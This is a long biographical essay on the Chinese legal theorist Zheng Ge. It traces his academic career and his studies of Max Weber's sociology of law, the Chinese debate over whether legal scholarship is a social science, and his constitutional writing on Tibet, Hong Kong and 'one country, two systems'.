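# Zheng Ge (郑戈): the career of a Chinese legal theorist, from Max Weber to artificial intelligence

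## Education, academic posts and public roles

Zheng Ge (郑戈) is a Chinese scholar of legal theory and constitutional law who teaches at the KoGuan Law School of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Much of his earlier work is about the German sociologist Max Weber and about China's constitution. His later work includes a 2023 book, *The Legal Configuration of the Digital Society*, and lectures on AI and the rule of law.

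Legal theory is the study of what law is, how it works and what can justify it, as distinct from the study of particular rules. Public law, with constitutional and administrative law at its core, sets up the organs of the state and governs their dealings with individuals. Doctrinal legal scholarship (法教义学) interprets valid legal rules and orders them into a consistent system. Given a new statute on poverty relief, a doctrinal scholar would work out who qualifies under it and how it fits with older statutes, while a legal theorist might ask whether the state owes its citizens relief at all. Zheng published two articles on welfare and poverty law in 2012. One of them took a "contractarian approach" to a welfare constitution. This is a legal theorist's approach, because a contractarian derives the state's duties from an agreement that its citizens could accept.

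### Sichuan and Beijing

The fullest account of his career is his entry in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's faculty directory, which is the source of every date in this table except the last.

| Date | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | Bachelor's degree in law | Sichuan University |
| 1991–1993 | Law enforcement officer | Public Security Bureau of Sichuan Province |
| July 1996 | Master of Laws | Peking University |
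| July 1998 | Doctorate in law | Peking University |
| 1998–2003 | Assistant professor | Peking University |
| July–September 2000 | Visiting scholar | University of Michigan |
| 2001–2002 | Visiting associate professor | Duke University |
| May 2002 | Master of Laws (LLM) | Duke University |
| 2003–2004 | Edwards Fellow | Columbia University |
| January 2004–January 2007 | Research assistant professor | University of Hong Kong |
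| January 2007–February 2014 | Assistant professor | University of Hong Kong |
| Probably from 2014 | Professor of public law | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |

Law is an undergraduate subject in China, and Zheng went straight from his first degree into the police, known there as "public security". The directory does not list his rank or duties. He later wrote about criminal justice as a scholar, publishing a 2008 article on the role of crime victims in Chinese criminal procedure and a 2010 essay on that year's "strike hard" campaign, one of the periodic drives in which the Chinese authorities punish crime faster and more heavily. The titles alone do not show whether his two years in the police led him to these subjects.

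Three years passed between his leaving the police and his master's degree, the usual length of a Chinese master's course at the time. He already had two articles published in 1994. *Dushu*, a monthly for general intellectual readers, carried one on the idea of culture, and a law journal carried the other, a 38-page history of European private law. Peking University awarded him the doctorate in 1998 and hired him the same year.

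The English title "assistant professor" corresponds only loosely to a Chinese academic rank. The ranks at Chinese universities were, in ascending order, assistant, lecturer, associate professor and professor, and an "assistant professor" of the late 1990s was usually a lecturer (讲师), a permanent member of the teaching staff. Zheng was productive in the post, and eleven of the 35 publications in the Shanghai directory date from 1998 to 2003, including a book on the history of Western legal thought and the first of his Weber studies.

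### The American visits

Zheng spent much of his time on the Peking University staff in the United States. In the summer of 2000 he was a visiting scholar at Michigan, a position that normally comes with a desk and library access but no teaching. In 2001–2002 he was a visiting associate professor at Duke, a position whose holder normally teaches for a fixed period while keeping a post at home. The Duke title was one rank above his title in Beijing, though a visiting title does not bring a promotion.

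He also took an LLM at Duke in the same academic year. This is a postgraduate law degree, usually lasting one year, that American law schools offer mainly to people who trained in law elsewhere. Zheng already had a doctorate, but the LLM gave him formal training in American law and, with it, the common law, in which much of the law develops through judges' decisions.

He also published on that subject. Two pieces on *The Common Law* by Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, appeared in 2003 and 2004. He also wrote the thirteen pages of entries from "Sa" to "Sc" for a large English-Chinese dictionary of Anglo-American law, published in 2003. Such work is slow and brings little credit, but Chinese lawyers who read English depend on it.

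The Columbia fellowship is named after R. Randle Edwards, who founded the law school's centre for Chinese law. It is also the most likely reason why biographies of Zheng disagree about when he left Beijing. FoodTalks, a Chinese food-industry information company, published a conference speaker's biography that has him at Peking University from 1998 to 2004. The Shanghai directory and a short biography from Peking University itself both give 2003 as the end date, which is the better year. The conference biography may include the months in New York in the Peking University post, leaving no gap between Beijing and Hong Kong, but this is a guess.

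The Peking University and FoodTalks biographies also list an undated visit to the University of Toronto. The visit does not appear in the Shanghai directory, whose dated entries stop in 2014, so it may have taken place later.

### Ten years in Hong Kong

Zheng joined the University of Hong Kong in January 2004 as a research assistant professor. In Hong Kong's universities this is a fixed-term post focused on research, with a light teaching load and no guarantee of a further appointment. In January 2007 he became an assistant professor, the entry rank of the regular academic staff, with a full share of teaching and administration. He held that rank for seven years.

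The move took him into a different legal system, as Hong Kong kept the common law after its return to China in 1997. Its law schools teach and examine in English. All four English-language publications in the Shanghai directory date from these years: two articles in the *Hong Kong Law Journal*, one in a Korean law journal on how China's legislature interprets its own statutes, and a chapter on administrative law reform in a 2010 book comparing China and Vietnam.

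While working outside the mainland's legal system, he still wrote mostly in Chinese for readers there. Of the 21 publications in the directory dated 2004 to 2014, 16 are in Chinese and one, a 2014 chapter on religion in Tibet, is in French. His long study of Tibet's place in the constitutional order came out in Chinese in 2010, two years before he published on the subject in English.

### The move to Shanghai

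Zheng probably started in Shanghai in 2014, but this is the least certain date in the chronology because the university's directory has no starting date for his current post. His job in Hong Kong ended in February 2014, and the Peking University biography lists nothing between Hong Kong and Shanghai. The directory's list of his publications also ends in 2014, although the page has a copyright date of 2018. This would make sense if he submitted the list when he arrived and nobody had updated it since.

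He arrived as a full professor, two ranks above the post he had left. He also supervises doctoral students. Chinese biographies mention this because Chinese universities have traditionally granted the right to do so separately from the rank of professor.

Neither the Shanghai directory nor the Peking University biography includes a reason for the move. The dean from 2008 to 2018 was Ji Weidong, a sociologist of law who had himself come from abroad, after twelve years as a professor at Kobe University in Japan. Shanghai Jiao Tong University also lists him as chairman of the China Computer Federation's association for computational law and as a consultant to Shanghai's national pilot zone for AI. Ji's interests seem close to Zheng's work on Weber and his later work on technology, but it is unknown whether this influenced Zheng in 2014, and Ji may have taken up the AI posts afterwards.

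The Peking University biography describes Zheng as "Professor of Law (Oriental Chair)". "Oriental Chair" is almost certainly a translation of 东方学者, the title of a professorship funded by the city of Shanghai, and has nothing to do with Oriental studies. The official English name is "Eastern Scholar", but when Zheng lectured at Southeast University in Nanjing in 2018, his hosts translated the title literally and introduced him as one of the "Oriental Scholars of Shanghai". Shanghai Normal University's *SHNU Teacher Conferred the Title “Oriental Scholar”* (2009) uses the same translation.

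The Shanghai Municipal Education Commission and the Communist Party committee responsible for science and education in the city set out trial rules for the scheme in *上海高校特聘教授（东方学者）岗位计划实施意见（试行）* (2007). The scheme was to fund 50 professors a year, mainly recruited from overseas, each to work full-time at a Shanghai university for three years. Candidates applied through the university that wanted to hire them. Specialists in China judged the applications in their field, and the city published the names of the successful candidates for seven working days so that anyone could object. The professors had to teach core courses, build a research team and compete for major national and city grants, and a review halfway through the term could end their funding.

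Each post came with a grant of 400,000 to 600,000 yuan, and the university paid the ordinary salary on top. Under the rules, the grant included a personal allowance of 100,000 yuan a year, or 300,000 over three years, which was between half and three quarters of the total. Shine's *Winners of Eastern Scholar award announced*, a news report on one of the early rounds, gives the lower grant figure as about 58,600 US dollars and describes 100,000 yuan of the total as a personal allowance, but the rules are the better authority.

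The conditions of entry fit Zheng's position in 2014 rather well. Applicants from within China already had to be full professors and to have spent at least two of the previous five years working or studying abroad. Applicants from abroad generally needed only to be assistant professors at a strong university. Zheng was one, so he would have met this condition if Shanghai counted Hong Kong as abroad. Applicants in the humanities and social sciences also had to be under 45, with exceptions for outstanding people. If Zheng was the usual age when he finished his first degree in 1991, he would have been close to that limit by 2014, so an application at about the time of the move is more likely than one years later.

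But those rules were seven years old by then and marked as a trial, so the city may have changed the sums or the conditions. None of the biographies gives the year of Zheng's award. Priority went to fields tied to high-technology industry, but a law professor was still eligible. The scheme had a separate age limit for social scientists, and the Shine report includes some among the winners.

### Editorial, advisory and media roles

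Zheng's entry in the Shanghai directory and his Peking University and FoodTalks biographies list no editorial posts, memberships of learned societies or advisory positions. This is weak evidence that he has none, since the directory entry is old and the biographies are only a paragraph or two long. Other records are hard to match to him because his name appears in Latin letters as both Zheng Ge and Ge Zheng, and many people whose names have different Chinese characters share that spelling. A "Ge Zheng" on an editorial board may be someone else unless the board also gives his university.

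Of the work listed in the directory, Zheng's four pieces in the magazine *China Reform* between 2010 and 2012 come closest to regular journalism. They covered the "strike hard" campaign, village elections and self-government, a lawsuit involving Congo, and the welfare constitution. The three with page numbers are four to six pages long, compared with 58 pages for his English article on Tibet from the same period. He was a repeat contributor rather than a columnist, a title he does not use in the directory.

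Zheng's confirmed public appearances are about technology. On 20 October 2018 he gave a lecture at Southeast University titled "Artificial Intelligence and Future Rule of Law", chaired by Wang Lusheng, an associate professor at the university's law school. Zheng complimented the school on its research into big data and AI in law, then began with the history of AI and how law came to deal with it. He was also a speaker for FoodTalks' *Tech Talks* at a food industry conference.

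According to the biography for that appearance, he has written more than 100 articles, many of them among the most cited in China. Speakers usually supply such texts themselves, so the citation claim is best read as his own or his hosts' estimate. The Peking University biography lists two specialities, constitutional law and legal theory. The FoodTalks biography, which is recent enough to include his 2023 book, adds legal and political philosophy, administrative law, and "Law and Technology". None of the 35 publications in the Shanghai directory is in that last field.

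## Max Weber and the question of what legal scholarship is

Zheng has written more about Max Weber (1864–1920), who trained as a lawyer, than about any other thinker. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's directory lists four of his works with Weber in the title, all from 2001 to 2007. Law was close to the centre of Weber's work. Fu Zaiming's early Chinese introduction to Weber's sociology of law quotes the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who placed the core of Weber's sociology in his work on law rather than in his studies of religion, politics or the economy.

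### Four ways to decide a case

Weber's sociology of law is part of *Economy and Society*, which his widow published. He classified legal thinking in two ways. It is rational if general rules or principles govern the decision, so that someone else could follow the reasoning and apply it to the next case. Otherwise it is irrational. It is formal if the court considers only what the law itself defines as relevant, and substantive if the court looks to religion, ethics, politics or the needs of the parties.

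Suppose a farmer borrows 100 silver coins and promises, in a sealed document, to repay them after the harvest. The harvest fails, he cannot pay, and the lender sues.

| Type of legal thought | How the court decides | The farmer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Formally irrational | By oracle, ordeal or oath, in a strictly fixed form | He must swear in set words that he cannot pay. If he stumbles over one of them, he loses. |
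| Substantively irrational | By the judge's sense of what is fair between these two people | The judge sees a hungry family and a rich lender and allows two more years. The next farmer may get nothing. |
| Substantively rational | By general principles from outside the law | A religious principle forbids lenders to take a family's livelihood, and every ruined farmer gets the same relief. |
| Formally rational | By general legal rules and legal logic | The contract is valid, the date has passed and poverty is no defence. He owes 100 coins. |

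Formal rationality came in two versions. In the older one, the court relies on outward signs, and the farmer is bound because his seal is on the document. In the later one, the court works with abstract concepts. It asks what makes a contract, whether these two people made one, and whether a general idea such as "impossibility" covers a failed harvest. Weber's model for this version was the work of nineteenth-century German professors who had turned Roman law into a system of concepts. They treated the system as if it had no gaps and a judge could derive an answer to any dispute from it.

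Real legal systems mix the types. A modern parliament may pass a bankruptcy law because it pities ruined debtors, which is a substantive aim. A judge who then checks only whether the debtor meets the statute's conditions is reasoning formally.

Weber called the second type "kadi justice", after the judge in a Muslim court, and he included the magistrates of imperial China in it. The Taiwanese sociologist Lin Duan, in his comparison of Weber with the historian Philip Huang, quotes Weber's description of a Chinese judge who decides by the standing of the parties and the fairness of the result, without even the sacred code that a Muslim judge had. Lin thinks that Weber was wrong and that Qing dynasty magistrates drew on statute, reason and human feeling together, as sources that were distinct but not opposed.

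In a reassessment of the "kadi justice" thesis, Zhang Lingyu objects that both Weber's Chinese critics and his defenders have tested it as a historical claim. Zhang argues that Weber meant it as an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided picture that makes the contrast with the West easier to see. This is a fair reading of Weber's method, but if the picture need not match what Chinese courts did, it cannot do much to explain why industrial capitalism did not begin in China.

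### Why capitalism wanted predictable law, and why England did not fit

Weber wanted to explain which circumstances had produced, only in the West, cultural phenomena of universal significance, or at least, he added, phenomena that Westerners like to think of in this way. Formally rational law was one of them. Li Meng starts from Weber's question in an essay on rationalisation and Weber's view of China.

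He traced it to two forces. Capitalism needed law that worked as predictably as a machine, and the absolutist state needed codified, uniform law, applied by trained officials who could make a career in any of its regions. Weber held that modern law required both forces. Wang Haiyan (2006) quotes the passage in an article on formal rationality and Chinese criminal procedure.

The reasons are practical. A manufacturer who spends heavily on machinery must wait years for the return, and meanwhile depends on hundreds of contracts with suppliers, buyers and lenders. He can plan for a harsh rule but not for rulings that depend on a judge's mood. In the farmer's case, a lender who knows that courts will enforce the debt in full can charge less interest than one who has to guess. The state can move an official from one province to another only if he finds the same law there.

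England was the obvious difficulty because it industrialised first and did so under the common law, without a code or much interest in logical system. Barristers learned their trade from other barristers rather than professors. *In the Spirit of Weber*, an essay on English law and modernity, treats Britain as the "deviant case" in Weber's scheme and finds the tensions in his thought unusually plain there.

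Weber answered that English judges followed precedent and came from a bar whose clients were mostly people with property, so a merchant could foresee fairly well what the higher courts would do. Litigation was also so expensive that the poor could seldom use those courts against him. But these answers give up part of the original claim. An English lender could have learned from earlier cases that the farmer would lose, without needing a gapless system of concepts. On this evidence, capitalism required predictability, and a logical system of law was one way to get it.

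*In the Spirit of Weber* raises a further problem, taken from an earlier critic, Ferguson. Weber argued that lawyers and politics, as well as economic forces, had shaped modern law. But if capitalism coexisted with fairly predictable law in both England and continental Europe, it may have been the decisive influence on both systems, despite their apparent differences. In that case, Weber's account of several causes is one possible interpretation, but the English evidence does not establish it.

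### The price of calculable law

Weber thought formal rationality had drawbacks as well as benefits. Under formal law, the farmer and the lender are equals, each free to sign or refuse. But the farmer had no seed for the spring and would have signed almost anything. Weber saw that freedom of contract most benefits people who already have property, because they can wait and the other side cannot. Formal rules protect the farmer from a biased judge, but they also prevent a sympathetic one from helping him.

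His larger fear was about the whole order that such law belongs to. Firms and government offices that run on fixed rules outperform those that do not, so they spread. People come to depend on them for their living and can no longer opt out. Officials handle each case by the rules, but it is nobody's job to ask whether the whole arrangement is worth having. At the end of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Weber called the result a casing as hard as steel, which English readers know as the "iron cage".

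Weber did not see substantive justice as an easy solution. Workers' movements, supported by some jurists, were demanding law that took outcomes into account, but a judge or official who may weigh outcomes has more power over the people before him. In *The Disenchantment of Logically Formal Legal Rationality* (2004), the American legal theorist Duncan Kennedy contrasts Weber with these jurists, whom he calls the "social current". Kennedy is most struck by how ambivalent Weber's endorsement of formal rationality was.

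Chinese lawyers have often been less ambivalent. Wang explains that Weber's analysis touched them because he seemed to have found that a lack of formally rational law had kept China from rational capitalism. Wang comes close to turning Weber's diagnosis of the West into a programme for China. He calls formal rationality a necessary but not sufficient condition of the rule of law, and he thinks that China, whose criminal procedure still had so little of it, did not yet need to dwell on its defects.

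### Zheng's studies of Weber

Zheng's main work on Weber began in the middle of this reception. "Max Weber on the Distinctiveness of Western Law" (2001) takes up the first 105 pages of the first issue of *Icarus*, a journal on ideas and society. In 2006 Law Press China published Zheng's book *Law and Modernity in Max Weber's Social Theory: An Introduction*, and a 22-page chapter on Weber's sociological approach to law appeared the same year. In 2007 Zheng published a short article on law and religion in a pluralist society "from a Weberian perspective".

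The texts could not be read, so the views described above on types of law, capitalism and the iron cage are Weber's, not Zheng's. The titles do show some change of subject. The 2001 study is about what sets Western law apart, which is Weber's comparative question. The book is about modernity, a condition that China shares, and the 2007 article applies Weber's ideas to a problem he did not write about in that form. But a study of the "distinctiveness" of Western law could either recommend that law or present it as a local product with local drawbacks, and the 2001 title would suit both purposes.

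In 2007 Zheng also reviewed *Where Should Chinese Legal Scholarship Go*, in which Deng Zhenglai complained that Chinese jurists had taken Western modernisation as their ideal and had no ideal of their own. Zheng called the review "Where to Go after Going out of a Cave". The title suggests that he doubted the replacement Deng offered, but a title is weak evidence, and the review is only three pages long.

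Zheng's 2006 chapter appeared in *Law in Social Theory*, a volume edited by Gao Hongjun and Ma Jianyin, whose title has since become the name of a Chinese current of scholarship. *Law in Social Theory: Origins, Theories and Questions* traces the current to jurists who came to social theory from history after China's reforms began. It lists five questions that occupy them: the modernity of law, its globalisation, comparison between civilisations, the function and meaning of law, and human freedom. Zheng's book fits the first of these, and his 2001 study fits the third.

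### Is legal scholarship a social science?

Three years before his long study of Weber, Zheng asked what sort of knowledge jurists produce. His paper "Is Legal Scholarship a Kind of Social Sciences?" appeared on pages 1 to 30 of the first issue of the *Peking University Law Review*, published in 1998. Its Chinese subtitle, which Jiang Daxing gives in a footnote to an article in *Economic Law Research*, describes the paper as a discussion of the nature and methods of "legal science", a phrase Zheng himself put in quotation marks.

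This article could not be read either, and its title is not enough to reconstruct its argument. Zheng reportedly reused the title for a 2022 book, but its publisher and contents are unconfirmed, and it may be a collection, a revision or something new. The old question of what legal scholarship is remains clear enough, however.

In 1847 the Prussian prosecutor Julius von Kirchmann gave a lecture on the worthlessness of jurisprudence as a science. He argued that what physicists study stays the same, while a legislator can turn whole libraries of legal learning into waste paper by changing a few words. Zheng Wenge (2025), a different scholar from Zheng Ge, believes that jurists have never quite recovered from this criticism. In an article on the insecurity of law as a science, he writes that school after school has found some respect in which law resembles science and concluded that law is a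 science.

The question is difficult partly because German *Wissenschaft* covers any systematic learning, including theology, whereas English "science" usually means the study of how things in fact behave. In *Is Law a Science?*, Zhou Yongkun (2024) traces the Chinese debate from the 1980s and finds that the answer depends on which sense people use. Everyone agrees that legal scholarship is a science in the broad sense, but the argument is circular. It cannot be a science in the strict sense, because it evaluates conduct and its claims cannot be verified by observation. People still disagree about the study of legal norms, which is the core of the subject. Zhou holds that a discipline that prescribes conduct cannot become one that describes regularities.

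Weber distinguished the jurist, who asks what a rule properly means, from the sociologist, who asks what people do because they believe the rule is valid. A jurist would ask whether a failed harvest releases a farmer from repaying a loan, while a sociologist would ask how often lenders sue after bad harvests and who wins. The jurist's question calls for reading the code and the sociologist's for court statistics, and neither method can answer the other question. Zheng must have known this distinction by 2001, since he wrote 105 pages on Weber's view of law, but whether it shaped his 1998 article is a guess.

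### The social-science approach and the doctrinal reply

The labels now used for the two sides came after Zheng's article. In a talk from about 2015 on the growth of the social-science approach to law, You Chenjun credits the term 社科法学 to Su Li, the pen name of the Peking University jurist Zhu Suli. Su Li used it in a 2000 essay, published in a journal the next year, in which he divided Chinese legal scholarship since 1978 into three waves. Until the end of the 1980s, most jurists based their arguments on Marx, Lenin and Mao, with some use of Montesquieu and Rousseau. In the early 1990s, the new market economy needed lawyers who could apply statutes, and legal interpretation became prominent. From the mid-1990s, some scholars turned to anthropology, sociology and economics to explain how law worked in Chinese society.

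Zheng's earliest book chapters belong to that third wave, at least by association. One appeared in 1997 in a volume on order and authority in rural society edited by the anthropologists Wang Mingming and Stephan Feuchtwang. Another, on "the social construction of legal interpretation", appeared in 1998 in a collection edited by Liang Zhiping, whom You names alongside Su Li as an early example of the approach.

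The term was then hardly used for over a decade. Meanwhile, the label "doctrinal scholarship" spread, especially after 2005, as young jurists returned from Germany. The two camps met in 2014 at a conference organised with Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, where more than fifty scholars, most of them born in the 1970s and 1980s, argued somewhat heatedly. You describes the quarrel as a clash between German and American legal traditions in China.

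Song Xuguang (2015) gives the fullest account of the attack on doctrinal scholarship. Critics say that judges often decide by interests and consequences and find the rule afterwards. They also say that statutes are political compromises with no single intention behind them, so doctrinal scholars have no fixed meaning to discover. The harshest critics add that lawyers insist on a special "legal" way of thinking because it protects their trade.

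Some doctrinal scholars answer that they too use evidence and make value judgements. That is true, but by saying it they concede a good deal. Their best reply starts from the judge's duty to follow the law. Suppose an economist proves that forgiving farmers' debts makes lenders refuse credit to the next generation of farmers. This is useful to know, but the judge still has to find out whether the law in force allows her to take it into account, and she cannot learn that from economics. As Song puts it, consequences may matter to a decision but cannot by themselves make it lawful, and empirical findings have to be fitted into a legal framework before they count in court. A country that wants judges to be bound by law therefore needs people who work out what the law requires.

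Most social scientists of law do not deny this, and they have little reason to. Su Li himself called training in interpretation and legal reasoning irreplaceable. In *How the Social Sciences of Law are Possible* (2021), Guo Dong rejects the charge that his side wants to replace doctrine. He argues that social research describes, explains and predicts facts, and so supplies knowledge that doctrinal work needs but cannot produce.

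The reply is weaker as a claim about China. Song cites the German jurist Ralf Dreier, who argues that doctrinal work depends on reasonably dense and consistent legislation, a basic consensus on values, and a legal profession that has absorbed both. Song believes that China has largely built the legislation and that doctrine can help to hold a divided society together. But whether China meets these conditions is a question of fact. He Xin (2021), in an article on studying law empirically, argues that law is not a closed system that develops by its own internal programme, regardless of its surroundings. If he is right, doctrinal scholars need the other camp's research to find out whether the conditions for their own work are met.

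### Hayek, Holmes and Fuller

Zheng's essays on three other thinkers return to the question of what rules and legal logic can achieve. The first, from 2002, is about knowledge and human action in the work of the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and no planner can collect it. General rules let these people use what they know without anyone directing them. This argument justifies predictable law in a way that Weber's account of capitalist demand for it does not.

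One of the two pieces on Oliver Wendell Holmes is about his pragmatism, and the other is about his method and its historical setting. Holmes opened *The Common Law* by saying that the life of the law had been experience and not logic. This makes him almost the opposite of Weber's German professors, and a natural author to study for someone interested in why England did not fit Weber's theory.

The third is Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who taught through invented stories. Zheng's 27-page chapter on "Lon Fuller's Fables" came out in 2008. In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller tells of King Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, such as keeping his rules secret, applying them to the past or demanding the impossible. Fuller concluded that public, clear and forward-looking rules have a moral value of their own. A decree that cancels last year's loans would help the farmer, but it would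 violate this "inner morality" because the lender could not have known of it in advance. *The Morality of Law* also distinguishes a morality of duty, which sets the minimum without which a shared undertaking fails, from a morality of aspiration, which concerns the pursuit of excellence.

Zheng translated that book. Wang Shuiming's 2006 review of *The Morality of Law* names him as the translator of the 2005 Commercial Press edition. In 1999 he had published a 17-page article on professional standards in legal translation. Fuller's book is the only one he is confirmed to have translated, but there may well be others, since the Shanghai directory has no section for translations and doesn't list even this one.

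## Constitutional law and the unity of the state

Between his studies of Weber and his work on technology, Zheng wrote mostly about China's constitution. He kept asking how a single state can hold regions that differ from the rest of it in religion, language or law. His main cases were Tibet and Hong Kong.

### Tibet

The Chinese constitution deals with minorities through regional ethnic autonomy (民族区域自治). Where a minority is concentrated, it has its own organs of self-government, which may adapt some national rules to local conditions but remain part of a unitary state. Zheng's 2012 article in the *Hong Kong Law Journal* is titled "Economic Development and Cultural Autonomy in Tension". An example of such tension is a new railway that may raise incomes in Tibet and bring in traders and officials who speak only Chinese.

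In the earlier Chinese version, "Culture, Development and National Regional Autonomy", Zheng had said he wanted to find out whether regional autonomy both helped Tibet's economy and protected its culture, and to test Western theories of multi-ethnic states against Chinese experience. A 2004 United Nations report had recommended that constitutions recognise ethnic differences and make room for them in public life, but it did not mention China. Zheng blamed Western scholars for treating China as an exception, and Chinese scholars for labelling such institutions "Chinese characteristics" instead of developing a theory that outsiders could debate.

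He then criticised Beijing for its reaction to Western pressure over Tibet. In his view, the government had carried out autonomy there fairly well, but when Western powers attacked its record, it tightened control over Tibetan religion and culture and treated Tibet mainly as a matter of national security. Zheng attributed this to a "victim mentality" that dated from the Opium War and did not suit a great power. He argued that China could safely keep to its own constitutional principles, because no state recognised the Dalai Lama's government in exile and China could easily restore order if it had to.

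This was fairly outspoken for an article in a mainland journal. But his case for restraint rests on China's strength, so it leaves open what Beijing would owe Tibetans if it felt less secure. Tibetan exiles also disputed his premise. In 2008 the Dalai Lama's side proposed "genuine autonomy" for Tibetans, and Beijing rejected it.

### Campaigns and interpretations

Zheng's 2010 essay on the "strike hard" campaign has the subtitle "alignment and conflicts between strategy and rule of law" in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's directory. China's police ministry announced the seven-month campaign on 13 June 2010, according to *Ministry of Public Security Launches Seven-Month Nationwide "Strike Hard" Campaign* (2010), a notice from the CECC, a US government commission on China. The targets included gun crime, human trafficking, telephone fraud and gambling. Such a campaign can align with the rule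 of law because the police are enforcing existing statutes. It conflicts with the rule of law if a robber sentenced during the campaign gets a longer prison term than one sentenced for the same crime after it ends.

Zheng's 2011 essay in the same magazine, *China Reform*, is about "the Congo case", almost certainly the lawsuit in which an American investment fund tried to collect a debt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in Hong Kong's courts. Under mainland policy, nobody could sue a foreign state, while the common law allowed suits over commercial dealings. Hong Kong's highest court asked Beijing for an interpretation of the Basic Law, the national law that serves as Hong Kong's constitutional document, and then ruled for Congo. The essay's title describes a "political-legal discourse" meeting "rule of law practice", and six years later Zheng made that meeting central to his account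 of Hong Kong.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions, answered the Hong Kong court. It can issue binding interpretations of statutes even when no case is pending. Zheng published an article on the "law and politics" of this power in 2008. The power is political because it is hard to say where interpretation ends and lawmaking begins. A judge who decides that "vehicle" includes bicycles settles one dispute, but a legislature that does so has in effect made a new rule for cyclists. Fu (2017), in *Guide to Legislative Interpretation in China*, concludes that interpretation and amendment are distinct as concepts but not in legislative practice. He infers that an interpretation is not retroactive unless it expressly provides otherwise.

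### What the "two systems" were

Zheng set out his view of Hong Kong in "One Country, Two Systems and National Integration", an essay in the June 2017 issue of *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), a journal of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He was an Eastern Scholar by then, according to the byline, which also lists his Shanghai post.

"One country, two systems" lets Hong Kong keep its own economic and legal systems under Chinese sovereignty. Zheng writes that Beijing understood the two systems as socialism and capitalism, two ways of running an economy, while most people in Hong Kong understood them as two political and legal systems. He traces the conflicts since 1997 to this difference.

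Zheng's evidence for Beijing's view is historical. The Communist Party left Hong Kong under British rule in 1949 because an open port was useful to an isolated country. In the 1980s and early 1990s Hong Kong was China's main source of outside capital, and its share reached 48.5 per cent in 1993. Zheng thinks this economic importance explains why Hong Kong obtained a high degree of autonomy. By 2015, however, the mainland was investing more abroad than it received, and Hong Kong had fallen to fifth place among the world's container ports. He concludes that the protesters who occupied central streets in 2014 to demand free elections had misjudged their position, because paralysing the city's economy would hurt Hong Kong and hardly anyone else.

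### Why the courts could not hold the country together

Zheng points out that English kings used the common law to build a state, although lawyers often praise it for restraining the state. Henry II sent royal judges around the country, and their decisions gradually displaced the local customs on which feudal lords relied. The British Empire later used courts in a similar way. People in its colonies could appeal to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, and those who might win there had a reason to accept British rule.

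After 1997, Hong Kong's final appeals stayed in Hong Kong. On the mainland, law traditionally served political aims, and officials had long disdained to put political decisions in legal terms. Zheng concludes that the institution that had tied Hong Kong to the British Empire now separated it from China. He advises Beijing to take the difference seriously, because Hong Kong people find openly political language hard to accept.

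The two traditions conflict in Article 158 of the Basic Law. Zheng reads it as giving the Standing Committee a complete and independent power of interpretation, while Hong Kong's courts interpret the law only under its authorisation and when deciding cases. Case law supports this reading. In a 1999 immigration case, Sir Anthony Mason, an Australian judge on Hong Kong's highest court, held that the Standing Committee's power was general and "free-standing", though he admitted that a lawyer trained in the common law might find this strange. Zheng proposes that a committee of mainland and Hong Kong experts, which already advises on the Basic Law, should handle major constitutional disputes, so that interpretations would look less political.

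### The bridge case

Zheng's main example of how courts can harm a society is a lawsuit over the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau. In October 2009 Hong Kong's environmental authority approved two environmental impact reports for the project. Chu Yee-wah, a public-housing tenant in Tung Chung, near the route, obtained legal aid in 2010 and asked the High Court to review the approval. She argued that the reports did not meet the requirements of the environmental impact ordinance.

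A judge quashed the approval in April 2011. Zheng writes that more than seventy connected projects stopped and over ten thousand workers marched in protest. Newspapers revealed that Chu supported the Civic Party, a pro-democracy party led largely by barristers, and that both her lawyers sat on its executive committee. The Court of Appeal restored the approval in September 2011. Chu did not appeal. She said she was uneasy about the workers who had lost work, and that others had talked her into suing. Her lawyers replied that the legal aid department had assigned them the case.

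The legislature had to approve another HK$6.5 billion, which brought Hong Kong's contribution to HK$48.5 billion. The government's lawyers cost HK$7.5 million and Chu's cost HK$1.49 million. In Zheng's view, many people in Hong Kong believe justice must be done whatever the consequences, and they overlook the social cost. He thinks social scientists have a duty to show that cost.

His account is imprecise. He refers to a stoppage of nearly a year, but the two judgments he dates are only about five months apart. He counts the whole HK$6.5 billion, about 15 per cent of the earlier HK$42 billion budget, as a loss caused by the lawsuit, without showing how much of it came from the delay. The case does show that one tenant's lawsuit could hold up a very large public project. It is weaker evidence against the courts, since a higher court reversed the ruling within the same year.

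### Integration and loyalty

Constitutional theorists distinguish accommodation, which gives groups or regions separate powers to match their differences, from integration, which gives everyone the same citizenship and leaves the differences to private life. Zheng defines "one country, two systems" as a temporary accommodation whose long-term aim is integration. He rejects the view of the Beijing jurist Chen Duanhong that its essence is a standoff between the two sides, arguing that a standoff describes the present but not the long-term aim.

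According to Cai Chimeng's 2025 article, "integrating" Hong Kong and Macau into national development became official policy later in 2017, with that year's Party Congress report. There is no sign that Zheng's essay influenced the policy.

The word "temporary" is hard to reconcile with another passage in his essay, where he quotes Deng Xiaoping's 1987 statement that Hong Kong's policies would stay the same for fifty years and would have even less need to change afterwards. Zheng takes this as a sign of openness about the future, but it sounds more like a promise to leave the arrangement alone.

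The most consequential step in Zheng's argument concerns Deng's requirement that patriots form the main body of those governing Hong Kong. Patriots had to respect their own nation, support China's resumption of sovereignty and do no harm to the city's prosperity and stability, but they did not have to approve of socialism. Zheng considers this test generous and holds that no court can apply it, because a legal order presupposes a political decision about who belongs to it and to whom they owe loyalty.

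This is why he defends the election plan that Hong Kong's legislature voted down in June 2015. Under it, all voters could have chosen the chief executive, but only from candidates approved by a nominating committee. Some people suggested an open election in which Beijing could refuse to appoint an unsuitable winner. Zheng calls this absurd, since a leader elected with millions of votes would then face a government that had rejected him. If Beijing must have a veto, using it before the vote does carry less risk of that crisis, though it also leaves voters less choice. The journal's editors pointed out that his argument makes the extent of Hong Kong's autonomy depend on how many of its people Beijing judges to be patriots.

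### Substantive justice

Zheng also criticizes Hong Kong's legal system from the left, writing that its formally rational law, in Weber's sense, conceals deep inequality. Hong Kong passed its first minimum wage law only in 2010 and set the rate at HK$28 an hour the following year. Law students had to study land and property law but could graduate without studying any labour or welfare law. He concludes that law is good at protecting a settled distribution of wealth but bad at changing it.

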